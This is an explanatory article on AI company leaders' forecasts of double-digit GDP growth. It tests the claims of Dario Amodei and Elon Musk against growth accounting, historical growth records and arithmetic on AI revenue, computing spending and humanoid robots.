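# AI company leaders' claims of double-digit GDP growth and what supports them

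## What does double-digit GDP growth mean?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of how much an economy produces in a year. Economic growth is the percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation, and double-digit growth means an increase of 10 percent or more a year. Rich countries grow far more slowly. US GDP grew 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

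Several leaders of AI companies think AI could lead to double-digit GDP growth. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, quotes that figure and argues against it for the next 10 to 15 years, though it accepts that nothing in standard growth theory rules it out. The meaning of a figure like 10 percent depends on the measure of output, the country and the number of years.

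### Output, productivity and the labor share

The Bureau of Economic Analysis defines GDP as the value of the final goods and services produced in the United States. Counting only final goods avoids double counting. The price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour, for example, so the baker's flour is not counted separately. Real GDP is adjusted for changes in prices. Gross national product is a similar measure that counts the income of a country's residents wherever they earn it. In 2021 it rose 10.6 percent in current dollars, according to the bureau's *Gross National Product* series, while real GDP rose 6.2 percent. Most of the difference was inflation, so a claim of double-digit growth is only interesting if it refers to real GDP.

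GDP per person is output divided by population, so total output grows at roughly the rate of population growth plus the rate of growth in output per person. Between 1929 and 2025, US real GDP grew about 3.2 percent a year and output per person grew a little over 2 percent, with population growth accounting for the difference.

Economists explain growth by splitting it into inputs and a remainder. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, writes output as

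output = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

where K is the stock of physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is labor adjusted for skill, and α is a number between zero and one. TFP stands for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and more labor do not explain. Suppose α is 0.4, capital grows 3 percent and labor 1 percent. The inputs then account for 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 percent growth. If output in fact grew 3 percent, TFP growth was 1.2 percent. New inventions end up in this remainder, but so do better management and plain measurement error, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It is also where most American growth comes from. Output per hour in US private business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP, counting the investment that rising productivity itself brings about.

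Economists usually estimate the exponent on labor, 1−α, from the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The labor share averaged 65.8 percent in US private business from 1948 to 2000 and had fallen to 61.3 percent by 2012. With a labor share of 60 percent, doubling a country's machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a third. Much of the debate over AI and growth is about whether machines can replace labor in that formula.

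### Rates and levels

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become very large differences in the level, meaning the size of the economy.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 percent | 14.2 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
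| 30 percent | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. If the economy becomes M times as large in T years, the annual growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes a country a hundred times as rich as at the start. If growth starts slowly, the later rate has to be higher. For example, if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

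The exercise makes people notice what they are predicting, but it doesn't prove anything about how much an economy can grow. By Jones's figures, US output per person rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. An American asked the same question in 1870 would probably have guessed too low. If output per person grew 10 percent a year, it would rise that much in 30 years.

Researchers call growth in world output "explosive" when it exceeds 30 percent a year. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) illustrated this rate in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson. He wrote that after 25 years of 30 percent growth, people would be about 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700). American income per person today is only about 100 times the level below which people starve.

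A burst of growth can also come from a level effect, a one-time rise in the size of the economy. Suppose a new technology makes an economy 20 percent more productive and firms take two years to adopt it. If the economy normally grows 2 percent a year, it would grow 11.7 percent in each of those two years and then return to 2 percent. It would be permanently 20 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but its double-digit growth would be temporary. If adoption took ten years, the same gain would lift growth to less than 4 percent a year, so growth depends on how fast a technology spreads as well as how large its benefits are.

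### Rebounds, war years and world figures

Very high growth figures most often come from recoveries. US real GDP grew 10.8 percent in 1934, 8.9 percent in 1935 and 12.9 percent in 1936, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. But the Great Depression had cut output by 26 percent, from $1,191 billion in 1929 to $877 billion in 1933, measured in 2017 dollars in the bureau's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series. Output in 1936 was $1,195 billion, so three years of growth averaging almost 11 percent had only returned it to about its 1929 level, largely because idle workers and factories were put back to use.

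Quarterly figures exaggerate this further because the bureau reports them at annual rates, which show how much output would change over a full year if the quarter's pace continued. In 2020, the official rate was -28.0 percent in the second quarter and 34.9 percent in the third. Output actually rose about 8 percent in the third quarter and remained about 2 percent below its level at the end of 2019.

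The United States has had one period of double-digit growth that took output well beyond an earlier peak. The bureau's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* implies growth of 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, when the government was mobilizing the economy for war. So a leading economy can grow this fast for a few years, but output fell almost 12 percent in 1946 and did not pass its 1944 level until 1951. Annual growth has not reached 10 percent since 1943. The closest it came was 8.7 percent in 1950.

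A forecast of 10 percent growth for the United States is a much weaker claim than the same forecast for the world. World growth is steadier than national growth because booms and slumps in different countries partly cancel out. The highest world growth in any year since 1961 is 6.6 percent, according to *World Full Year GDP Growth* by the data aggregator Trading Economics. China made up 16.9 percent of the world economy in 2023, according to figures published by its State Council, so 10 percent growth there would add only about 1.7 points to world growth.

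### The record at the frontier

Economists call the richest and most productive countries the technological frontier, and they usually use the United States to represent it. US output per person has grown steadily, averaging 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007, according to Charles Jones. The rate was 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent after, and it reached 2.55 percent from 1995 to 2001, the fastest period he lists. Electrification, the car and the computer all arrived between 1870 and 2007, and none of them changed the average by a full percentage point.

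Over a longer span, growth has sped up, so two percent a year is not a fixed rate. In Western Europe and the United States together, output per person grew about 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006.

It is hard to tell from this history how much further growth could rise. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent has some precedent. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the ancient rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, the same reasoning makes 300 percent plausible. Jones thinks the robust finding is that growth once rose by about 3 percentage points. Davidson conceded that the ratio is an unreliable guide, but replied that an economist in 1600 who reasoned like Jones would have dismissed the 3 percent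 growth that later came. His reply counts against treating past rates as a ceiling, but it doesn't make 10 percent likely. Reaching 10 percent would require adding seven or eight points to today's American rate, more than twice the increase over all of modern history.

### Why catching up is a weak precedent

Some countries behind the technological frontier have grown at close to 10 percent a year for decades. In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Eric Werker (2012) searched national data from 1960 to 2010 for periods of eight years or more in which real GDP grew by an average of at least 10 percent a year. He found 33, with no more than one per country. They include Japan (1960–69), Hong Kong (1960–68), Singapore (1962–75) and China (1977–2010). The United States had no such period, and neither did South Korea, despite its economic success.

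Many of the other cases have little to do with new technology. Exports of natural resources drove or helped 17 of the 33, and nine were at least partly recoveries from conflict. Werker notes that starting to pump oil raises recorded GDP almost mechanically, by the market value of the oil. The few places on his list that were already rich were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which grew on oil and gas, and Macao, which grew on tourism and gambling.

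The East Asian economies are the more serious comparison. *The Growth Report* (Commission on Growth and Development, 2008) studied the 13 economies that had grown 7 percent a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. It concluded that "sustainable, high growth is catch-up growth." A country behind the frontier can buy machines that already exist and learn methods that others spent decades developing. It can also move underemployed farm workers into factories, where each produces far more. None of the 13 began with income per person above $3,500 (in 2000 prices), Japan's level in 1950.

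These advantages shrink as a country uses them up. Among 1970 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, those that were poorer in 1960 grew faster over the next half century. Charles Jones finds that starting income alone accounts for 75 percent of the variation in their growth. Japan reached 85 percent of US income per person in 1995, then slipped back to about 75 percent. China's growth averaged 8.9 percent a year from 1979 to 2023, but the World Bank judges that its reliance on investment and export manufacturing has largely reached its limits. According to the NBER's summary of *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, a study by Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, China's period of very rapid growth was already the longest on record, and fast growers usually fall back toward the historical average of about 2 percent per person.

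The United States has no richer country to copy, so to grow at 10 percent a year it would have to invent new methods, as well as install them, several times faster than it ever has in peacetime. Believers in AI-driven growth expect AI to do exactly this. East Asia's experience does not rule that out, because those countries never tried to invent at that pace. It does show that a society can build and re-equip itself at close to 10 percent a year for decades when it knows what to build.

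### What GDP leaves out

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending, so a service that is free to its users has almost no weight. If a student replaces a paid tutor with a free AI one and learns just as much, measured output falls unless the tutor finds other paid work. GDP also excludes consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, which can be large. Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access.

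A sector's share of GDP also shrinks as it becomes more productive. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Food became so cheap that agriculture, once about half of US GDP, is now a couple of percent, and further improvement in farming barely raises GDP. Similarly, the number of calculations a dollar buys grew by more than 30 percent a year without a matching acceleration in the economy. Statisticians try to record better quality as a fall in price, but this is difficult for products that had no earlier version.

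Health is perhaps the largest omission from GDP. If a drug adds ten healthy years to a patient's life, GDP includes the price of the drug and the output from any extra work the patient does, but not the value of the years themselves. A cheap cure that replaces expensive treatment can even lower GDP. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a broader measure of welfare that includes life expectancy, leisure and inequality. Western Europe's output per person is about 75 percent of the American level, but the two look much closer on this measure.

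Michael Spence, the Nobel laureate who chaired the growth commission, expects this problem to be severe with AI. He told Vikram Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, that the transformation may barely show up in the statistics. If Spence is right, AI could greatly improve people's lives while GDP grows at 3 or 4 percent. That possibility doesn't support a forecast of 10 percent GDP growth, because such a forecast is about output that people pay for. The forecast can still be compared with the past growth rate of 2 percent, which leaves out the benefits of antibiotics and the internet in the same way.

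## What has Dario Amodei claimed, and how does he reach his figures?

Since 2024 Amodei has mentioned growth rates ranging from 5 to 25 percent a year. He says growth could reach these rates if AI becomes much more capable, and he usually gives dates for the technology rather than for the growth. The only calculation he has offered starts from AI companies' revenue and yields about three extra percentage points of growth. He relies on his own judgment for the rest of the increase to 10 or 15 percent.

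### A dream scenario for developing countries

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do once "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners that can do any digital work a person can. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is best known for its claim that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He discusses economic growth later, in a section on poverty.

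His figure there, 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, has two parts. Several East Asian economies grew about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and Amodei credits planners who made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He thinks AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks could plausibly match or beat that record. New technology in medicine, energy, construction and transport might add another 10 percentage points as it spreads. He calls the combined result a "dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default.

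He was also less sure about growth than about inventions, because human constraints and complexity limit what intelligence can do for an economy. He described himself as "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could bring unprecedented growth rates.

The essay's estimate for Africa is slightly optimistic. Amodei writes that 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, with GDP of about $2,000 per person, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years of that growth multiplies output by 6.2, which would give $12,400 per person if the population stayed constant, a little below China's roughly $13,000. Five years would give only $5,000. If the population keeps growing about 2.5 percent a year, output per person after ten years would be closer to $9,700.

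The East Asian precedent suits the countries he was writing about, since they too have room to catch up with richer ones. The essay contains no growth rate for rich countries or for the world.

### How the figure moved to rich countries

Seven months later, Amodei described to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) an American future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced and 20 percent of people have no jobs. Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. He gave a timeframe of one to five years for the job losses but none for the growth. In August 2025, the businessman John Collison interviewed him for *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), mentioned his talk of 10 percent annual growth and asked whether slowing AI down was therefore the bigger risk. Amodei did not dispute the number. He began his answer by talking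 about relatives who had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

Most of his other figures date from January and February 2026. In January, he told the *Wall Street Journal* at the World Economic Forum in Davos that growth of 5 to 10 percent could come with 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers published the same month, he called much faster growth "almost guaranteed" and said he had suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible".

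He credited the 2024 essay again when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). That credit is only partly right, because the essay gives both numbers for developing countries and presents 20 percent as the dream scenario, not the top of an ordinary range. In the 2026 versions, Amodei leaves out the word "dream" and applies the figures to "the economy" without naming a group of countries or giving a new argument for the change.

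The 10 to 15 percent growth figure that Moll and Imas dispute comes from a *New York Times* interview published on February 12. A week later, at the India AI Impact Summit, Amodei speculated that AI might bring growth to around 10 percent in the developed world and 25 percent in India, as Business Today (2026) reported. The India figure is higher than the dream scenario of 16 months earlier. He expected more in India because of its technical talent and eagerness to adopt AI, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026).

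| Date | Occasion | Growth per year | Economy | How he put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | 20 percent | Developing countries | A "dream scenario" |
| May 2025 | Axios | 10 percent | United States, from context | A scenario, with 20 percent jobless |
| Jan 2026 | Davos | 5–10 percent | Not named | Possible, with 10 percent unemployment |
| Jan 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | 10–20 percent, sustained | Not named | "May be possible" |
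| Feb 2026 | *New York Times* | 10–15 percent | United States, from his arithmetic | AI could push growth this high |
| Feb 2026 | Patel | 10–20 percent | "The economy" | "We may get" it |
| Feb 2026 | India summit | 10 percent; 25 percent | Developed world; India | "I wonder" |

The figures from early 2026 differ more than they appear to. Over 15 years, growth of 5 percent a year doubles an economy, while growth of 20 percent a year makes it about 15 times as large. The figures are better read as meaning "far faster than before" than as estimates.

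He has become more confident since 2024. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that with powerful AI "growth and economic value will come very easily" and that distributing the benefits would be the hard part, according to a transcript.

Amodei gave Patel dates for the technology, but not for fast economic growth. He was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow quickly or take as long as five years, though he doubted it would take that long. These estimates imply that fast growth could begin around 2030.

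### From AI revenue to GDP growth

In the *New York Times* interview, Amodei reasoned that AI revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. If that continues a little longer, the industry will soon be adding a trillion dollars a year to an economy of 20 to 30 trillion, which means "a few percent" more growth. He then gave figures of 5, 10 or 15 percent and said, "There's no science of calculating these numbers."

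The tenfold growth figure comes from Anthropic's own revenue. Amodei told Patel that it rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added a few billion more in January 2026. Few companies have ever grown this fast. But these are three years of data from one firm, and some of its customers would otherwise have paid a competitor, so the industry as a whole may grow more slowly.

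Amodei didn't expect the pace to last either. He told Patel that it couldn't because "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. He also declined to buy computing capacity on the assumption that the pace would continue, since being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company. He was more confident that revenue would reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest scenario he found plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and the trillions two years later.

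Some of the speed also comes from the way companies report revenue. Annualized revenue is recent sales projected over a full year. Amodei gave Patel an example, which he presented as an extrapolation rather than a plan, in which annualized revenue rises from $100 billion at the end of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company growing at a steady rate between those two points would take in only about $390 billion during 2027, because most of the growth comes late in the year. That is about $350 billion more than in 2026, or 1.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

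### What a trillion dollars of revenue adds

If the industry added $1 trillion in one year and every dollar were new output, US growth would be about 3.3 percentage points higher, since US GDP is about $30 trillion. The same amount would add less than one point to world growth, because the world economy is well over $100 trillion.

Some of that revenue is not new output. A customer might pay $100 to a software company, which pays $60 to an AI developer, which pays $40 to the owner of a data center. The three companies report $200 of revenue between them, but GDP counts only the customer's $100, because the other two payments are for inputs to the software. If the data center is abroad, its $40 is an import, so US GDP counts only $60 of the $100.

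AI revenue can also replace other production. Suppose a company spends $6 million a year on customer support staff, then switches to an AI system that serves the same customers for $2 million a year. The AI developer's contribution to GDP rises by $2 million, but the company's own contribution falls by $2 million because it now buys a service it used to produce itself. The owners are better off and the staff have lost their pay, but total output is unchanged. GDP rises only if the former staff produce something elsewhere or the company uses its savings to expand.

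If AI revenue rises by a trillion dollars and then levels off, GDP stays higher, but growth falls back. Adding 3.3 percentage points to the normal 2 percent growth every year for a decade would require AI to produce about $13 trillion a year by the end, a quarter of the economy.

All of these corrections lower the estimate, but revenue can also understate AI's contribution to GDP. Customers pay for AI because they expect it to be worth more than it costs. If a manufacturer pays $2 million for a system that lets it produce $5 million more, GDP rises by the full $5 million, provided the manufacturer needs no other extra inputs. Competition between AI companies would widen this gap by lowering prices without reducing the benefits.

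Amodei also told Patel that if AI helped cure every disease, there would be an "enormous consumer surplus", whatever share of the money went to AI developers and drug companies. But GDP leaves out most gains in health, so this is a stronger argument for valuing AI above its revenue than for expecting 10 percent GDP growth.

### The missing step

A trillion dollars of new revenue could therefore come with no growth or with much more than 3.3 points. To get from "a few percent" to 10 or 15 percent, Amodei would need to estimate how much measured output rises for each additional dollar of AI revenue. The table shows the increase required if the industry added $1 trillion a year and the economy would otherwise have grown 2 percent.

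| Total growth | Extra growth needed | Extra output per year | Extra output per dollar of new AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3 points | $0.9 trillion | $0.90 |
| 10 percent | 8 points | $2.4 trillion | $2.40 |
| 15 percent | 13 points | $3.9 trillion | $3.90 |
| 20 percent | 18 points | $5.4 trillion | $5.40 |

A ratio of 2.4 isn't absurd for a single company with a good use for AI. But for 10 percent growth, all AI spending would have to average that ratio, including the spending that only replaces workers. The average would also have to hold as the industry grew by a trillion dollars or more every year.

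The industry could instead add $2.4 trillion of revenue a year, all of it new output. Another year or two of tenfold growth would produce that, but Amodei expects growth to slow well before then.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei relies more on AI speeding up scientific research, biomedical innovation, manufacturing, supply chains and the financial system. This could raise total factor productivity enough to add far more to output than AI companies earn, and it is probably the strongest reason to think that their revenue understates AI's economic effect. But he doesn't say how much output a given speedup in research would add, or how soon. The move from a few percent growth to 10 or 15 percent depends on that, and his remark that no science exists for such numbers is fair.

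His arithmetic alone gives about 5.3 percent growth, the usual 2 percent plus 3.3 points. This is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, an estimate they base on the economics of growth rather than on revenue. Anthropic has since developed a formal economic model, which its co-founder Jack Clark cited in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026). Moll and Imas note that the model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

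### The compute ceiling

Amodei also has an argument for why growth won't be higher still. It came up when Patel asked how AI companies could ever make a profit if each new model costs far more to train than the last. Amodei replied that training costs must eventually level off, because "at some point you run out of money in the economy". Patel objected that the economy would be growing too. It would, Amodei said, perhaps by 10 to 20 percent a year, but the industry's computing capacity is tripling every year, and he didn't believe the economy would grow 300 percent. (Tripling is growth of 200 percent.)

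Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy only while its share of the economy is rising, and that share cannot pass 100 percent. Amodei's own estimates show how soon this limit would matter. He put the computing capacity that the industry was building in 2026 at 10 to 15 gigawatts, measured by the electricity it uses, and thought it might reach 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. If capacity tripled in each of the next two years, the annual cost would reach $27–40 trillion in 2031, about as much as the entire US economy produces in a year today.

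The argument is sound for spending on computing. The number of calculations can keep growing faster than spending, because each dollar buys more of them every year. But the argument doesn't limit GDP growth to any particular rate. Amodei takes 10 to 20 percent as given and concludes that growth in computing spending must slow to match. The same reasoning would work with GDP growth of 50 percent a year, and spending growth would level off at a higher rate.

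Amodei also treats the economy's growth as a limit on how fast computing can grow. Economists who take explosive growth seriously consider the opposite case, in which AI and robots build more chips, power plants and robots, and this drives growth in the rest of the economy. Amodei may be right that this won't happen, but tripling compute isn't evidence either way.

### Fast growth with mass unemployment

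Amodei often predicts high growth together with high unemployment. At Davos he called the combination "the signature of this technology" and said that the world had almost never seen it before, PYMNTS reported. The United States had both during the recovery of 1934 to 1936, when unemployment remained above 10 percent, but people were returning to work as the economy grew. There is no good precedent for the rapid growth with job losses that Amodei expects from AI.

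His explanation in *The Adolescence of Technology* starts with farming. When machines did part of a farmer's job, the farmer became more productive and earned more. Even with 90 percent of a job automated, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. When machines took over nearly all farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern. He thinks AI will be good at most kinds of mental work at once, including the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move into. Developers also find and fix each model's weaknesses quickly, so any work left for people may not last long.

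Both halves of the forecast therefore assume that AI can substitute for human labor in general. If some of the work still requires people, they keep their jobs, but their limited time holds back output. If AI can do nearly everything, output can grow much faster and workers lose their bargaining power. The two halves are consistent with each other, but they do not follow if AI merely helps workers rather than being able to replace most of them.

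The labor economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that the Axios scenario implied a 30 percent jump in labor productivity, which he called "a wildly unprecedented vision". A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent, employment falls by a sixth, so for output to grow 10 percent in the same year, each remaining worker has to produce 32 percent more. If the job losses are spread over five years, with 10 percent growth in each, the required increase is about 14 percent a year. CNN reported that labor productivity grew only 2 to 3 percent a year when computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s.

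CNN also asked how the economy could grow so fast if the unemployed couldn't afford to buy anything. Production generates income equal to the value of its output, so the money to buy the goods would exist, but much of it would go to the owners of AI companies and other capital. It is unclear whether they would spend or invest enough of it. Amodei favors redistribution and suggested to Axios that perhaps 3 percent of AI revenue could go to the government. On a trillion dollars of revenue, that is $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of US GDP, which would provide little for each unemployed person if one worker in five had no job.

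He has softened the employment half of the forecast since then. In May, Fortune (2026) described him as open to the Jevons argument, which holds that when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that the work does not disappear. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's warning runs to 2030, so this doesn't refute it, but the forecast of fast growth with high unemployment still depends on a prediction about future AI.

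### Fifty percent growth in Silicon Valley

A national growth rate can also hide large differences between places. Amodei told Patel he worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, while the rest of the world grew not much faster than it does now. He thinks people close to the AI industry are the first to hear about new tools and adopt them. *The Adolescence of Technology* adds that startups that need few workers could displace large, slow companies elsewhere, leaving a growing share of the world's wealth in one region.

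In this scenario, national growth would at first be below 10 percent. If Silicon Valley and its surroundings produced 4 percent of US output and grew 50 percent a year while everywhere else grew 2 percent, the national economy would initially grow 3.9 percent a year. The region would take about four years to reach a sixth of the economy, which would raise national growth to 10 percent. The rest of the country, which began as 96 percent of the economy, would still be growing 2 percent a year.

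## What have Musk, Altman, Hassabis and other leaders claimed, and on what grounds?

Elon Musk runs Tesla, SpaceX and the developer of the chatbot Grok. Unlike Amodei, he has predicted when fast growth itself will arrive, so official statistics will soon show whether the earliest of his forecasts is right. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mostly describe enormous economic change without giving a GDP growth rate. Satya Nadella of Microsoft treats 10 percent growth as a benchmark that AI has not yet met.

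### Musk's deadlines

On December 24, 2025, Musk posted that double-digit growth was coming "within 12 to 18 months". He added that if applied intelligence is a proxy for economic growth, "which it should be", triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, ForkLog reported. He didn't name a country, but Asianet Newsable took him to mean the United States, where new data had just shown the fastest quarterly growth in two years.

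His deadline falls between late December 2026 and late June 2027. He did not specify in the post whether he meant a single quarter or a full year. The difference is large, because output has to rise only 2.4 percent in a quarter to grow at a 10 percent annual rate.

On September 18, 2026, Musk posted a much lower guess, that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4 percent, "maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). He gave no grounds for it, as The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) pointed out. Federal Reserve officials' median forecast was 2.4 percent, and their highest was 2.9 percent.

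The simpler interpretation of the two posts is that Musk now expects less than half the growth he predicted in December, at least for 2027. Both posts can come true only on a narrow reading. If the US economy grew at an annual rate of 10 percent in one quarter of 2027 and 2 percent in the other three, it would be 3.9 percent larger by the end of the year, but Musk didn't describe anything like this. Even 4 percent would be a marked acceleration, since growth was 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.5 percent in the second.

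### The G20 figure

On September 1, Musk told a G20 meeting in North Carolina by video that AI would probably "increase the global economy by 20 to 30 per cent", according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). He called this a rough estimate and equated it with $20–30 trillion per year.

A 20 to 30 percent increase in the size of the world economy is a change in the level of output, not a growth rate. The larger economy would produce roughly an extra $20–30 trillion every year, so "per year" applies to the dollar amount, not the percentage. Several outlets reported the percentage as a growth rate. Financial News (2026) wrote that AI could increase the size of the world economy by 20–30 percent annually, and The Standard wrote that it would add 20–30 percent to global economic growth.

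A gain of 20 to 30 percent, Musk's range, would add only 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years, or 3.7 to 5.4 points if spread over five. World growth is normally about 3 percent, so even a 30 percent gain would lift it to 10 percent only if the whole gain arrived within about four years. Growth would then fall back.

In the same speech, Musk predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would be able to do almost any task that doesn't involve moving physical matter, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026). He expected physical work to take longer because robots need supply chains. His estimate for AI without robots therefore seems to be a one-time gain of 20 to 30 percent, even though he expects such AI to do nearly all digital work. This makes his December deadline harder to defend, because few humanoid robots will be at work by mid-2027,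 and double-digit growth by then would have to come from software that firms adopt almost at once.

### Intelligence as a proxy for growth

Musk bases his forecast of triple-digit growth on his claim that applied intelligence is a proxy for economic growth. He suggests that if the amount of useful thinking done by machines doubles every year, the economy should grow at a similar pace.

Standard growth accounting gives a different answer, because even a fast-growing input adds to output only in proportion to its share of costs. If an input with cost share s becomes m times as large and everything else stays the same, output becomes m^s times as large, the same formula Jones uses for capital and labor.

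Suppose American firms spend $300 billion a year on AI, which is 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy. Suppose also that the amount of AI they use triples in a year, the pace at which Amodei thinks the industry's computing capacity is growing. Output rises by a factor of 3^0.01, or only 1.1 percent, because the other 99 percent of inputs haven't changed. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

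| AI's share of costs | Annual spending in a $30 trillion economy | Output growth when AI use triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.3 trillion | 1.1 percent |
| 5 percent | $1.5 trillion | 5.6 percent |
| 10 percent | $3 trillion | 12 percent |
| 20 percent | $6 trillion | 25 percent |
| 60 percent | $18 trillion | 93 percent |

For output to double in a year, AI's share of costs would have to be 63 percent, slightly more than the share that goes to all American workers today. So Musk's proxy works fairly well if AI takes over essentially all human labor, including physical labor, and accounts for the same share of costs as labor does now, but it works badly if AI is only a very useful tool.

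AI's share of costs can also shrink as AI improves. The outcome depends on how easily AI replaces other inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, firms shift their spending toward AI and its share rises. If it is below one, AI mainly complements other inputs. Its price then falls faster than its use grows, so most spending goes to the inputs that are still scarce, and these limit how much the others can produce. The price of computing has long been falling without a matching increase in economic growth, which fits this second pattern.

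The best defense of Musk's claim is the argument Amodei relies on, that AI could speed up research and so raise total factor productivity. But growth would then depend on how many useful inventions AI produces and how fast firms adopt them, so the amount of intelligence would no longer be a proxy for growth.

Musk's own figures don't support triple-digit growth either. IANS (2026) reported that he told the G20 that production of AI chips was rising 40 to 50 percent a year. Even if the economy grew as fast as chip production, it would grow by at most 50 percent a year, although each generation of chips and software also does more than the last.

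### The robot argument

Musk has a second argument that doesn't rely on the proxy. At Davos in January 2026, he said that with enough humanoid robots, economic output is average productivity per robot times the number of robots, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. In May 2025, he told a forum in Saudi Arabia that the world economy could become ten times as large, though the remark as quoted by The Washington Times (2025) included no timeframe. By March 2026 he had given one, telling the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that the economy would be more than ten times its current size in ten years, according to StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. That requires growth of 26 percent a year.

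At the G20 he said he expected well over a billion humanoid robots in ten years, each producing five times as much as a human worker, so that together they would out-produce all of humanity. He argued that a robot's usefulness is the product of its software, its AI chip and the dexterity of its hands, all of which are improving exponentially. He also expected robots to build more robots, slowly at first and then very quickly.

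A robot that worked at human speed around the clock would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40, so five times a worker's output is less extravagant than it sounds. The difficulty is building a robot that can do the work reliably across many jobs.

A billion such robots would do the work of five billion people. About 3.6 billion people have jobs today, so Musk is right that the robots would out-produce them on these assumptions. But total labor would rise to only 2.4 times its present level. If all other inputs, such as factories, land and raw materials, grew in step, output would also rise to 2.4 times its present level, or 9 percent growth a year over ten years. If the other inputs stayed the same and labor's share were 60 percent, output would rise by 69 percent, or 5.4 percent a year.

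This would be extraordinary for the world economy, but far short of a tenfold increase. An economy ten times as large would need about 6.5 billion robots, each doing the work of five people, with all other inputs growing in proportion. Musk did predict at Davos that there would be more robots than people, so the "well over a billion" he gave the G20 perhaps means several billion, but that figure as stated doesn't support the tenfold claim.

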